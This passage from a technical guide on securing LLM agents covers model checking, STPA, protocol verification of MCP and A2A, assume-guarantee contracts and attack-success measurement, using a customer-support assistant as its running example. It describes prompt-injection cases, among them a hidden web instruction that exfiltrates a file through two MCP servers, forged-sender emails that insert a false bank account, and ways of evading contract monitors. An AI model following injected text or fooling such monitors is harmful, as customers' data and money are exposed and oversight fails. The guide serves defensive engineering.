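The variables allow 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations, but the assistant can reach only 20 of them. For example, `last` can't be "okafor" while the prompt is empty. Five of the reachable states come before the reply: no record, Ms Okafor's alone, the attacker's alone, and two states with both records, since either one can be fetched last. From each of these five, the assistant can write to any of three addresses, which adds the other 15.

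Ten of the 20 states break the invariant. One of the shortest leaks has two steps: look up Ms Okafor's record, then send the reply to the stranger. To remove it, the company might add the rule that a reply may go only to the customer whose record the executor fetched last. Running the search again gives a three-step leak. The one-customer rule, which also refuses a second customer's lookup, removes that leak as well. (Both rules take effect after the first lookup, so a general answer with no record in it can still go to anyone.)

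| Rule in the executor | Reachable states | States that leak | A shortest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | Look up Okafor, send to stranger |
| Send only to the customer fetched last | 12 | 2 | Look up Okafor, look up attacker, send to attacker |
| One-customer rule | 8 | 0 | None |

A careful reader could have done all this on paper. The method becomes valuable when the system also has retries, an approver who may be slow, several tools and more than one email in progress, because events can then happen in more orders than anyone could list by hand.

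### Finding the properties worth checking

A model checker checks only the properties someone has written down. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding these properties. It works back from losses to the interactions that could cause them, including interactions in which no part fails. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) present it mainly for aircraft and similar systems, but they say it also works for security.

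The analyst first lists the system's stakeholders and what each of them values, then defines a corresponding loss for each value. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Its description shouldn't mention a component or a cause. For the support assistant, "a customer's record data goes to somebody else" is therefore a better hazard than "the model obeys an injected instruction". It also covers a mix-up between two customers with the same name.

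Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Each command in the diagram can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst considers each way in turn. The table lists these four ways for the executor's command to send a reply.

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Property for the formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The executor sends no reply to a customer's question | Every question eventually gets a reply |
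| Giving it causes harm | The executor sends a reply while another customer's record is in the prompt | `NoLeak` |
| Wrong time or order | The executor sends a reply before the approver has released it | No sending before release |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because sending an email is a single event | None |

Leveson and Thomas require every entry to state its context, since no engineer would include a command that was always unsafe. The context also makes the method work well with model checking, because a phrase like "while another customer's record is in the prompt" translates almost word for word into a condition on the model's variables. The first row is harder to use, because the any-output assumption allows the language model to request no email at all.

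STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts keep an entry even when a safeguard already covers it. The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about, including wrong feedback and commands that a component receives but doesn't carry out. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a slightly longer checklist to systems built on machine learning, and counts a data scientist's change to the model as one of the commands to examine. The paper reports that language models were useful for working through the checklist, which is a sensible way to use them because people then review the suggestions.

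### The calendar agent

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, follow this route from losses to a machine-checked model. Their example agent resolves calendar clashes. It has one tool for listing events, one for changing an event and one for sending an email.

In their opening scenario, a user adds a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a meeting with a colleague called Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock and the user agrees. The agent then emails the participants about the change and mentions the appointment. The user approved the new time but not the wording of the email. The scenario has no attacker and no injected text, so a search for prompt injection would not have found this leak.

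The analysis lists stakeholders, including people who never use the agent. The user values privacy, so one loss is the exposure of private information. The other participants value prompt news, so another loss is a late notice. Each loss leads to a requirement:

- Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private reasons unless the user authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly tells all the other participants.

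Ordinary code can't judge what is "essential" or "private", so Doshi and colleagues replace these words with conditions it can check. Under their first specification, all details of an event must be kept private from everyone who isn't attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may include data that must be kept private from its recipient. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so he may learn nothing about it, and no software has to recognise that the title is sensitive. The second specification requires that one email to each participant directly follow every change to an event.

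The two specifications can conflict. One cautious policy considered in the paper forbids the agent from sending any email after it lists the user's events. But an agent that has to list events to find a clash could then never send the notices that the second specification requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events before the agent writes the email, or allowing only approved templates. Their policies sort actions into those that software always blocks, requires, permits without asking, or permits only with the user's confirmation.

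They wrote the design in Alloy, a modelling language based on relations between objects, whose analyser searches every trace up to a set size. Without the policies, the analyser quickly found traces in which private data was sent out in an email, but it found none once the policies were added. They also confirmed that the policies still allowed useful traces, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants.

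The result is preliminary because it concerns a design, and the policy engine that would intercept real tool calls is still future work. The design also depends on correct labels, which tools don't reliably supply. Most agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024, and MCP's descriptions of tools are optional hints. Doshi and colleagues propose making labels for capability, confidentiality and trust compulsory. This would help with a company's own tools, but a dishonest outside supplier could still mislabel a tool.

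### Checking the protocols between agents

MCP connects an agent to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents so they can delegate tasks to one another. If either protocol allows an unsafe sequence, every product built on it inherits the problem. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, described formal verification of such systems as a largely open problem.

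A few months later, in *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) built TLA+ models of five protocols: MCP, A2A, two others for communication between agents (ANP and ACP), and ACP-Client, which connects code editors to programming agents. For each protocol, they extracted the requirements from its documents, recorded whether each was worded with "must", "should" or "may", and generated the model from these records. They extracted 37 requirements for MCP alone.

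Zheng and Zhang's attacker starts with the powers that Dolev and Yao defined in 1983 for studying cryptographic protocols. This attacker controls the network and can intercept, alter, replay or insert any message. Zheng and Zhang add three powers that matter for language models. The attacker can plant instructions in a tool's output, forge or exaggerate the description of what a tool or agent can do, and pass on delegated permissions beyond their original scope.

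Their models have three kinds of action. Protocol actions are steps the documents allow, environment actions are accidents such as an expired credential, and adversary actions use one of the attacker's powers. A trace therefore shows whether a violation needs an attacker. The small model of the support assistant can't show this, because `Lookup` covers both obeying an injected instruction and innocently mixing up names. An analyst who needs this distinction would split `Lookup` into two actions.

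Zheng and Zhang then check 11 principles, each written as an invariant. One is delegation monotonicity, which says that an agent can't hand out more than it has. For all agents a and b, where a ≠ b:

delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a]

Suppose a scheduling agent is allowed to read a calendar and lets a mail agent read it too. The formula holds because reading the calendar is among the scheduling agent's original capabilities. If the mail agent then passes the permission to a third agent, the formula fails because reading the calendar is not among the mail agent's original capabilities. The formula seems to forbid this even when the scheduling agent would have agreed. A designer who wants to allow sub-delegation with the original holder's consent needs a different formula.

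Another principle requires an agent's credentials to stop working when its session closes. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, a follow-up by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), TLC finds an MCP trace in which a session opens and closes with no attacker involved, yet the credential stays valid.

| | *AgentRFC* | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in single protocols (5 protocols × 11 checks) | 33 | 35 |
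| Tests on real software | 42 | 80 |
| Models of combined protocols | 5 | 8 |
| Violated conditions in combined models | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

Only some of the 33 violations break a protocol's own rules. MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, but its reference software does no sanitising, and in the follow-up's tests five injected instructions passed through it unchanged. Nobody knows how to remove every injected instruction, but doing nothing still breaks the rule. Other violations concern matters that the protocol documents don't address. For example, A2A fails the monotonicity check because it sets no limits on delegation. This is a gap in the design, measured against a principle the researchers chose. Zheng and Zhang tag each finding to show which kind it is, and a company that reads their results should look at the tags before the total.

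A trace in a formal model is only a prediction about software, so the researchers tested the traces on real software. They wrote adapters that turn each step of a trace into a call to the software, then checked whether the same condition failed. *AgentRFC* did this for the reference software of two protocols and for some official servers. In the follow-up, tests confirmed 12 of the 35 single-protocol findings, and the other 23 are based only on the specification.

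### Secure parts that fail together

Zheng and colleagues recount an attack that the security company Snyk described. An agent uses two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to another text format. A user asks for a summary of a page that contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows the instruction, reads a private file through the conversion server, and sends the contents to the attacker through the fetching server. Both servers work as designed, but the system lacks a rule that text from the web must not authorise reading a file and sending it out, and neither server can enforce that rule.

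Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, attribute part of the difficulty to differing assumptions about trust. MCP treats tools as trusted, while A2A allows for untrustworthy agents. An agent with no access to a sensitive tool can therefore delegate a harmless-sounding task to an agent that has access, making that second agent a confused deputy. Two agents can also delegate a task back and forth forever. To rule out such failures, the paper specifies 30 properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, including the property that every request eventually gets an answer.

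Zheng and Zhang search for these failures by joining two protocol models through a bridge, the software that carries content from one protocol to the other. In one trace from the combined MCP and A2A model, an injected instruction in a tool's output reaches the bridge, which then gives an A2A agent more authority than anyone had granted it. Neither protocol's log records this step. In another pattern, an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol goes through the other, which has no consent step.

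Of the 21 conditions for combined protocols, 20 failed, and none of these failures would have shown up in a model of a single protocol. The other condition held because of how the model was built. The high failure rate is better evidence about the protocol documents than about deployed products. No protocol has rules for the bridge, so the models let it do nearly anything, whereas a real company might have written its own checks. The follow-up's lower rate isn't directly comparable, since 12 of its 43 conditions test whether a bridge stays within limits set by the model.

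The support assistant could acquire the same weakness. Suppose the company lets it pass delivery questions to a courier's agent through A2A. The one-customer rule checks lookups and emails, so it doesn't run when the assistant delegates a task. An analyst who adds a `Delegate` action to the model, and extends the invariant to cover it, will get a two-step leak: look up a record, then delegate. Every new connection needs this treatment, even if both sides have passed their own reviews. (Contracts, which state what each part assumes and guarantees, offer a way to do this without rebuilding the whole model.)

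### What a clean result means

If TLC finds no violation, the invariant holds in every state it searched, and the size of that search depends on the analyst's bounds. *AgentRFC*'s models have two or three agents and two capabilities. The follow-up limits each trace to 12 operations. A violation found within these bounds does occur in the model, but the searches would miss an attack that needs four agents or 13 operations.

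Analysts keep the bounds small because of state explosion, which *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification* (2026) calls the method's most notorious problem. With n customers, the basic support assistant has (n + 2)(1 + n·2ⁿ⁻¹) reachable states, which is 20 for two customers, 61,452 for ten and about 515 billion for thirty. For the same reason, Zheng and colleagues combined protocols only in pairs, although real agents may use three or more.

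Sometimes a short argument shows that a small search is enough. If a run of the support assistant leaks one customer's record to another address, deleting the lookups of everyone except the victim and the recipient leaves a run that is still possible and still leaks. A search with two customers and a stranger is therefore enough to check this property. A better design can also reduce the number of states. Under the one-customer rule, there are only 3n + 2 states for n customers, or 92 for thirty. For harder cases, *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques* checks communication protocols using both model checking and proof of a simulation relation, meaning that one model can match every step of another.

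An error in the formal model can make TLC report a leak that doesn't exist. If the analyst forgets the line in `Lookup` that stops lookups after the reply, TLC will find this trace even under the one-customer rule: send a general answer to the stranger, then look up Ms Okafor's record. `NoLeak` fails even though the email left before the record arrived. Zheng and Zhang put violations caused by the formalisation in one category and those caused by ambiguous documents in another. Replaying a trace on the real system usually shows which kind of violation it is.

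False reassurance is more dangerous, because when the checker finds no violation, there is no trace to examine. In *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+*, Wayne modelled a controller that keeps a number within a target range while the outside world disturbs it. He checked that the number settles down if the disturbances eventually stop, and TLC found no violation. TLC's head developer then pointed out that every step of the controller also counted as a disturbance. The disturbances in the model never stopped, so the check would have passed no matter what the property required to happen after they did.

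An analyst can guard against this by checking a claim that ought to fail. For the support assistant, the claim might be that no customer ever receives a reply based on their own record. If TLC finds no counterexample, the assistant can't do its normal work in the model, so the finding of no leaks is worthless. Analysts need to be especially careful if a language model wrote the formal version. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

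Even a correct model also covers only the actions it contains. If an assistant leaks records through image addresses, a search of the eight-state version would miss the leak, because that version has no action for a mail program fetching an image. The analyst should therefore compare the model's actions with the outgoing flows in the system diagram.

### When to add probabilities

Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each transition and computes the chance of ever reaching a forbidden state. PRISM is a well-known tool for this. In the simplest kind of model, a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state.

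Suppose the support assistant has an approver but no one-customer rule, and the language model has drafted an email that leaks a record. Each time the approver sees such a draft, there is a 10% chance that the approver releases it, a 60% chance that the approver refuses and the assistant tries again, and a 30% chance that the approver refuses and the assistant gives up. If x is the probability of an eventual leak, then x = 0.1 + 0.6x, so x = 0.25. Retries therefore raise the chance of a leak from 10% to 25%. Nobody could reliably calculate such probabilities by hand for a system with several loops that affect each other.

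Reliable transition probabilities are hard to obtain. *ProbGuard* estimates them from recorded runs by counting how often the agent moved from one state to another. If an agent left one state 200 times and went to a forbidden state 30 of those times, the estimate would be 15%. These estimates reflect past behaviour, and the probabilities will change when an attacker adapts. An analyst can leave the attacker's choices open and compute the highest probability of reaching a forbidden state under any attack strategy, but the remaining probabilities still have to come from tests of the exact version in use. There is little experience to draw on, since *ProbGuard* was the only one of the 38 studies reviewed by Dantas and colleagues that used probabilistic methods.

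Adding probabilities to the search is worth the extra effort when no simple rule can make the forbidden state unreachable, retries or repeated approvals make the overall probability hard to work out, and someone has measured the probabilities of the individual steps. For example, it can help a company choose between retry limits, because the comparison may hold even if the probabilities are somewhat wrong. The ordinary search is enough for the customer-record leak, because it shows, without an estimate of the language model's reliability, that the one-customer rule removes the leak.

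## Writing contracts for AI components

A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Contracts let an analyst check one part of a system at a time, instead of searching the whole formal model again after every change.

### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G. A component meets its contract if G holds in every run in which A holds, written A ⇒ G. The contract requires nothing of a component when A is false, so a contract with an impossible assumption is worthless because every component meets it. The software described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) checks that some environment could satisfy each assumption and that some component could meet each contract.

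Two components fit together if the first one's guarantee, G₁, implies the second one's assumption, A₂. The analyst can then conclude A₁ ⇒ G₂ from A₁ ⇒ G₁, G₁ ⇒ A₂ and A₂ ⇒ G₂. Only G₁ ⇒ A₂ involves both components. If a supplier updates the first component, the analyst rechecks only A₁ ⇒ G₁. A replacement with a different contract is also acceptable if it assumes no more and guarantees no less than the original.

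The support assistant contains a loop, because lookup results go back into the prompt and the model then makes another request. To avoid circular reasoning, the analyst lets each guarantee depend only on what held at earlier steps, starting from a prompt that contains no records.

### A contract for the support assistant

Suppose each incoming email opens a ticket. Ordinary code compares the sender's address with the registered addresses and writes the matching customer on the ticket, or "none" if there is no match. The basic executor, which checks only that requests are well formed, would then be safe if the model met the guarantee that every tool call parses and names only the ticket's own customer.

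Nobody can give this guarantee for the model. The developer could add the assumption that emails contain no instructions aimed at the model, but any stranger can make that assumption false by sending an email that does. Even without an attacker, the model might confuse two customers with the same name. Tests could show that the guarantee holds in 99.9% of runs, but the executor assumes that it always holds.

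A validator, which is ordinary code between the parser and the executor, can enforce the same sentence:

```
def allow(call, ticket):
    if call.tool == "lookup":
        return (ticket.customer is not None
                and call.customer == ticket.customer)
    if call.tool == "send_email":
        return (call.to == ticket.reply_address
                and no_images_or_links(call.body))
    return False
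```

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket code | The database holds each customer's correct address | A ticket's customer and reply address come from the same database entry |
| Language model | Nothing | Some text |
| Parser and validator | The ticket code's guarantee | Every call they pass on parses and names only the ticket's own customer |
| Tool executor | The validator's guarantee | Record data goes only to the registered address of the customer it concerns |

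The second row is the any-output assumption written as a contract. The validator is also stricter than the one-customer rule, which lets the model choose the first customer. (If the ticket has no customer, the validator refuses all lookups, and the sender can receive only a general answer.)

Writing the table makes it harder to overlook where the ticket code gets the reply address. If a stranger forges Ms Okafor's address, the reply still goes to Ms Okafor, so nothing leaks. But an email can carry a separate "reply to" address. If the ticket code used that address, the stranger would receive the record even though the validator worked correctly.

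In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend contracts that cover the meaning of the data as well as its format, including units, uncertainty and where each item came from. They acknowledge that such a contract records expectations but does not guarantee them. When an assumption fails, they want the component to report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess. For example, if a couple share one email address, the ticket should be marked "unknown" and the validator should refuse the lookup.

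Contracts also make the courier's agent easier to add. The company writes one new contract, under which the validator passes on only a parcel number that belongs to the ticket's customer. The courier's answer enters the prompt as untrusted text, but the model's contract holds for any prompt, so the other contracts stay the same. However, sending the parcel number to the courier breaks the rule that record data may go only to the customer, so the company has to write down an exception.

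### Contracts over a sequence of tool calls

The validator above checks each call separately, but Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent enforces contracts about the order and number of calls. It converts each contract into an automaton, a small machine that reads one call at a time and tracks what has happened. One contract forbids refunds before an approval and limits them to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after approval, ContrAgent blocks the call before the refund tool runs and returns the reason to the agent.

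A rule that every refund needs a confirmation is harder to enforce, because the agent could always send the confirmation later. ContrAgent reminds the agent to send it and records a violation if the session ends without a confirmation. It also distinguishes failed assumptions from broken guarantees, so an operator can tell whether the agent misbehaved or a service supplied bad authorisation data.

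In the main test, agents handled customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. Written procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is good evidence that outside enforcement doesn't depend on the model following instructions. It is weaker evidence that people will write the right contracts, because ContrAgent's were derived from the benchmark's own procedures. Even with that advantage, the contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs when these were replayed, and almost all of the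 misses came from gaps in what the contracts covered.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo's recordings of prompt injection attacks on 22 models. The contracts blocked any call with side effects if its target came from a tool's output, unless the user had named the target or the task legitimately required it. This cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Contracts learned from the attacks cut it to 1.7%, but the researchers tested those on the same attacks, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how well they would stop new ones.

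Most of the successful attacks (82%) made no malicious tool call, and some of these put false text in the agent's answer. The rest used only legitimate values, so the check had nothing to flag. The attacks were also replayed, so they couldn't adapt to the defence. ContrAgent recognises an untrusted address by finding the same text in a tool's output, so an attacker might get past it by having the model assemble the address from pieces. Labels would still mark that address as untrusted.

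A count of broken contracts also needs interpretation, because a single rule can greatly affect it. On another benchmark, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four tries on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area, but it always broke a rule in at least one of the four. The main cause was a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, all four tries were correct and compliant on 19% to 59% of tasks.

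### Perception contracts

A validator can compare a tool call with a ticket. No validator can compare a camera's distance reading with the true distance, because nobody knows the true distance while the car is moving. A perception contract gets around this by replacing the vision model with a set M(x), which contains every reading the model may give when the true state is x. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

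- **Conformance:** for every state x and every permitted condition e, such as the light or the weather, the actual reading belongs to M(x).
- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe if each reading is any member of M(x), including the worst one.

A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder to prove.

Li and colleagues build the set from data. They choose the number of samples using n = −ln δ / (2ε²). To be 99.9% sure (δ = 0.001) that true conformance is no more than one percentage point (ε = 0.01) below the measured figure, they would need 34,539 samples. They run the vision model on that many randomly chosen states and conditions, fit a curve through the readings, and add a margin around the curve wide enough to include the desired share of readings plus ε. Strictly, the formula applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, so an analyst should measure conformance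 again on fresh data.

If the correctness proof fails, the algorithm narrows the permitted conditions or starting positions and tries again, until it finds either a proof or a counterexample. When applied to a system that guides an aircraft to the runway from 2,300 metres away, it identified conditions in which the landing is safe and others, such as a low sun, that might make it unsafe. The safe conditions become the contract's assumption.

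Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry. Full braking slows it at 8 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. The camera gives a reading every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 2 m between readings.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and vision model | Daylight and no fog | Each reading is within 2 m of the true distance |
| Controller | Readings within 2 m; the car starts more than 30 m away | Full braking begins while the lorry is still more than 28 m away |
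| Brakes | A full braking command | The car stops within 25 m |

The controller brakes and keeps braking once a reading is 32 m or less. The last reading before that was above 32 m, so the true distance was more than 30 m. One interval later, the true distance is still more than 28 m. The car therefore stops with more than 3 m to spare.

In fog, the error might grow to 6 m. Braking could then begin just over 24 m from the lorry, and the car would hit it at about 4 m/s even though the controller and brakes worked as designed.

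Suppose instead that 1% of readings fall outside the 2 m bound. One bad reading at the wrong moment uses up 2 m of the 3 m margin, and two in a row can cause a crash. If errors were independent, both readings in a given pair would be bad one time in 10,000. Consecutive bad readings are more common than that because whatever spoils one reading, such as glare, usually spoils the next. The safety rate for journeys therefore can't be calculated directly from the 99% conformance rate for readings.

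A controller can also use the contract in reverse, to work out the set of possible true states from a reading. If the reading is 33 m, the true distance is between 31 m and 35 m, and a cautious controller acts on 31 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) used such a set to land a small drone safely where a controller without it failed. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested the idea on simulated cars in rain and fog. When the controller treated the vision model's output as correct, 45 of 54 scenarios ended in a collision or a lane departure. Acting on the riskiest possible state prevented 33 of the 45 and made journeys only 2.8% longer. In the other 12, the true state was outside the set that the contract allowed. On test data, the set included the true state 91.2% of the time.

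### Guarantees for particular situations

A single error bound for all conditions has to be wide enough for the worst one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the system's states into regions and calculates a separate bound for each, which makes the safety analysis less pessimistic.

Averages, by contrast, hide weak spots. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) gives a component a separate guarantee for each combination of conditions and measures how much evidence supports it. In the paper's test on driving photographs containing 24,650 people, a vision model found 65.3% of them overall and 65.0% in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. CUBICS adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so its estimate for those foggy conditions is 6/24, or 25%, with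 a warning that the evidence is thin.

The overall figure depends on how often each situation occurs naturally, but an attacker can wait for fog. A security analysis should therefore use the figure for the worst situation an attacker could choose or create. Herd and colleagues also found that mistakenly assigning clear-weather results to a rare situation makes the guarantee for that situation look better than it is. They leave combining several components' contracts to future work.

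### Combining contracts that hold with some probability

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives each contract a lower bound p on the probability that it holds and a confidence c in that bound. The evidence for a contract can be a proof checked in Lean (which gives p = 1), a set of simulated tests, or a stated assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, if brakes work 99% of the time and perception works 97% of the time, both work at least 96% of the time. This bound holds even if the failures are related. If the evidence for each contract is independent, the confidences multiply, so two bounds at 99.9% confidence give a combined bound at about 99.8%.

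The main case study is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate readings if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses a machine-learning vision model and has no guarantee, so the any-output assumption applies to it. The system takes the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because the median is either one of their readings or a value between them.

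The proof covers 35% of the simulated scenes, so Vin and colleagues tested only the other 65%. After eight hours, they could show that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the system as a single unit for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined method beat within 15 minutes. In a second case, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the lower bound was 99.81% with the combined method and 99.61% with testing the system as a single unit.

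The gain comes from not testing what somebody has already proved or assumed. The results hold only for the simulated mix of scenes, which an attacker wouldn't keep to. The braking study also simulated the camera's reading as the true distance plus a little random noise, instead of using a real vision model. A bound of 94.59% still allows a failure in about one run in 18. An attacker who dazzles the laser and puts a misleading picture in front of the camera corrupts two of the three readings, so the proof about the median no longer applies.

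### Inputs chosen by an adversary

All these probabilities describe inputs drawn at random from some collection, so they don't apply to inputs chosen because they cause failures. Suppose the support assistant's model mishandles one ordinary email in a million. An attacker who finds a wording that causes the failure can reuse it in every email, and the model will then mishandle close to 100% of them, even though the estimate for ordinary emails was correct.

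*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers about software that controls physical machines. A typical assumption is that the data a system encounters in use will resemble the data its developers collected. Only 8.5% of the labels given to the assumptions concern sensing or perception, even though many of the safety guarantees depend on it. About 1% of the guarantees concern security, partly because the survey left out security papers.

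Some methods adjust a guarantee when conditions change. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the old model still describes it. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. This method suits changes such as a move to a city with different weather, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who behaves normally during data collection and attacks later.

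Certified robustness is a guarantee that holds for the worst input within a limit. For a classifier f, an input x and a radius r, it is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label would get at least a share p of the votes, no change to the image smaller than r = σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is about 0.58. Because p is estimated by sampling, this guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

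The certificate covers every attack within the radius, including those nobody has thought of, which testing cannot do. But the radius is tiny. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, changing a single value from one extreme to the other is a change of size 1, which is already outside the radius. A sticker on a stop sign changes thousands of values. The certificate also applies to only one image at a time, and it shows only that the label stays the same within the radius, so the label may still be wrong.

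No comparable bound exists for the free text that strangers send to the support assistant. The size of an edit is a poor guide to what the output should be, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An analyst can certify a text classifier against swapping words for listed synonyms, but a prompt injection adds whole sentences. More fundamentally, the attacker writes the entire email, so there is no original version from which to measure a radius. The analyst instead has to use the validator to limit what the output can do.

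### Contracts in the threat analysis

An attacker can try to break any assumption in a contract. The threat model should list each assumption with a monitor that detects when it fails, or an owner responsible for keeping it true. For the support assistant, the list might start like this.

| Assumption | How an attacker could break it | Monitor or owner |
|---|---|---|
| The registered address belongs to the customer | Persuade staff to change it, or take over the customer's mailbox | The head of customer support owns the procedure for changing addresses, and the system notifies the old address |
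| The ticket's reply address comes from the database | Put a different "reply to" address in the email | An automatic test sends such an email after every software update |
| Every tool call passes through the validator | Use a tool that somebody added later without connecting it | A monitor compares the tools' logs with the validator's log |
| The validator and the executor read a call in the same way | Have the model write a call with two customer fields, so that each program uses a different one | The engineering team owns a single parser that both programs use |
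| The filter recognises every image and link | Have the model write a link in an unusual form | The send-email tool sends plain text only, and the engineering team tests how common mail programs display it |

The monitors also depend on assumptions. ContrAgent, for example, relies on the agent's software to report every call accurately, and Xiao and colleagues treat protecting those reports as out of scope. An attacker who can alter the reports can hide a forbidden call, so the table needs a row for the reports as well.

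A monitor must also raise an alarm when an assumption fails. Formally, a component can't break a contract whose assumption is false, so a log that records only broken contracts would stay empty if fog made the car's assumption false. The contract should state how the system responds to a failed assumption. The car could slow down until its stopping distance allows for the larger error, and the support assistant could pass the ticket to a person. Some assumptions have no practical monitor, such as the claim that nobody tampered with the vision model's training data. Each of these needs a named owner, supporting evidence and a date for checking it again.

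## Measuring how often attacks on the component succeed

The validator still lets some attacks through. A stranger can email the support assistant from Ms Okafor's forged address and hide an instruction in the message. The reply goes to her registered address, so no record leaks. But if the model follows the instruction, Ms Okafor receives a genuine company email telling her to pay her next bill into the attacker's bank account. Removing links and images doesn't prevent this, because an account number is plain text.

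To judge how serious this is, the company needs to know how often the attack would work. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a defined test that achieve the attacker's goal.

### Defining the test

The success rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which just over 62,000 of 1.8 million attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%. The same article gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must use a different denominator. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons between rates that measure different things.

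The company should therefore write down the conditions before anyone starts testing.

| Condition | Setting for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Goal | A customer receives a reply that gives a false payment account |
| Access | The attacker can send emails from any address, has a customer account and knows what the defences are |
| Budget | Two skilled testers for a week, plus an automated attacker with a fixed amount of computing |
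| Tries | Up to 50 emails aimed at one customer |
| System | The exact model version, instructions, tools and safeguards in use |
| Success check | Code searches each reply for the false account number, and a person reads a sample |

The customer account is included because the attacker can't see replies sent to Ms Okafor. An attacker with an account can practise by writing in their own name and reading the replies. Testers without this feedback would underestimate the risk.

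Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an attack can also fool a model used to judge whether it succeeded, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording how much useful work the system still does and how often it asks a person to approve something. Otherwise, an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score.

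### From a count to an interval

Suppose the testers try 300 different emails and none succeeds. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If none of n attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is approximately 3/n. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

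If 6 of the 300 emails succeed, the estimate is 2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The report should give the interval as well as the estimate, because small counts are easy to overinterpret. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which some requests went to an older fallback model. Attackers succeeded once in 1,653 runs with the fallback model and four times in 5,471 runs with Fable 5.1. Anthropic concludes that the fallback does not reduce robustness. The counts are consistent with that, but the interval for the fallback model extends to about 0.34%, so that model could also be several times more vulnerable than Fable 5.1.

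### Repeated tries

An attacker can usually try more than once. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

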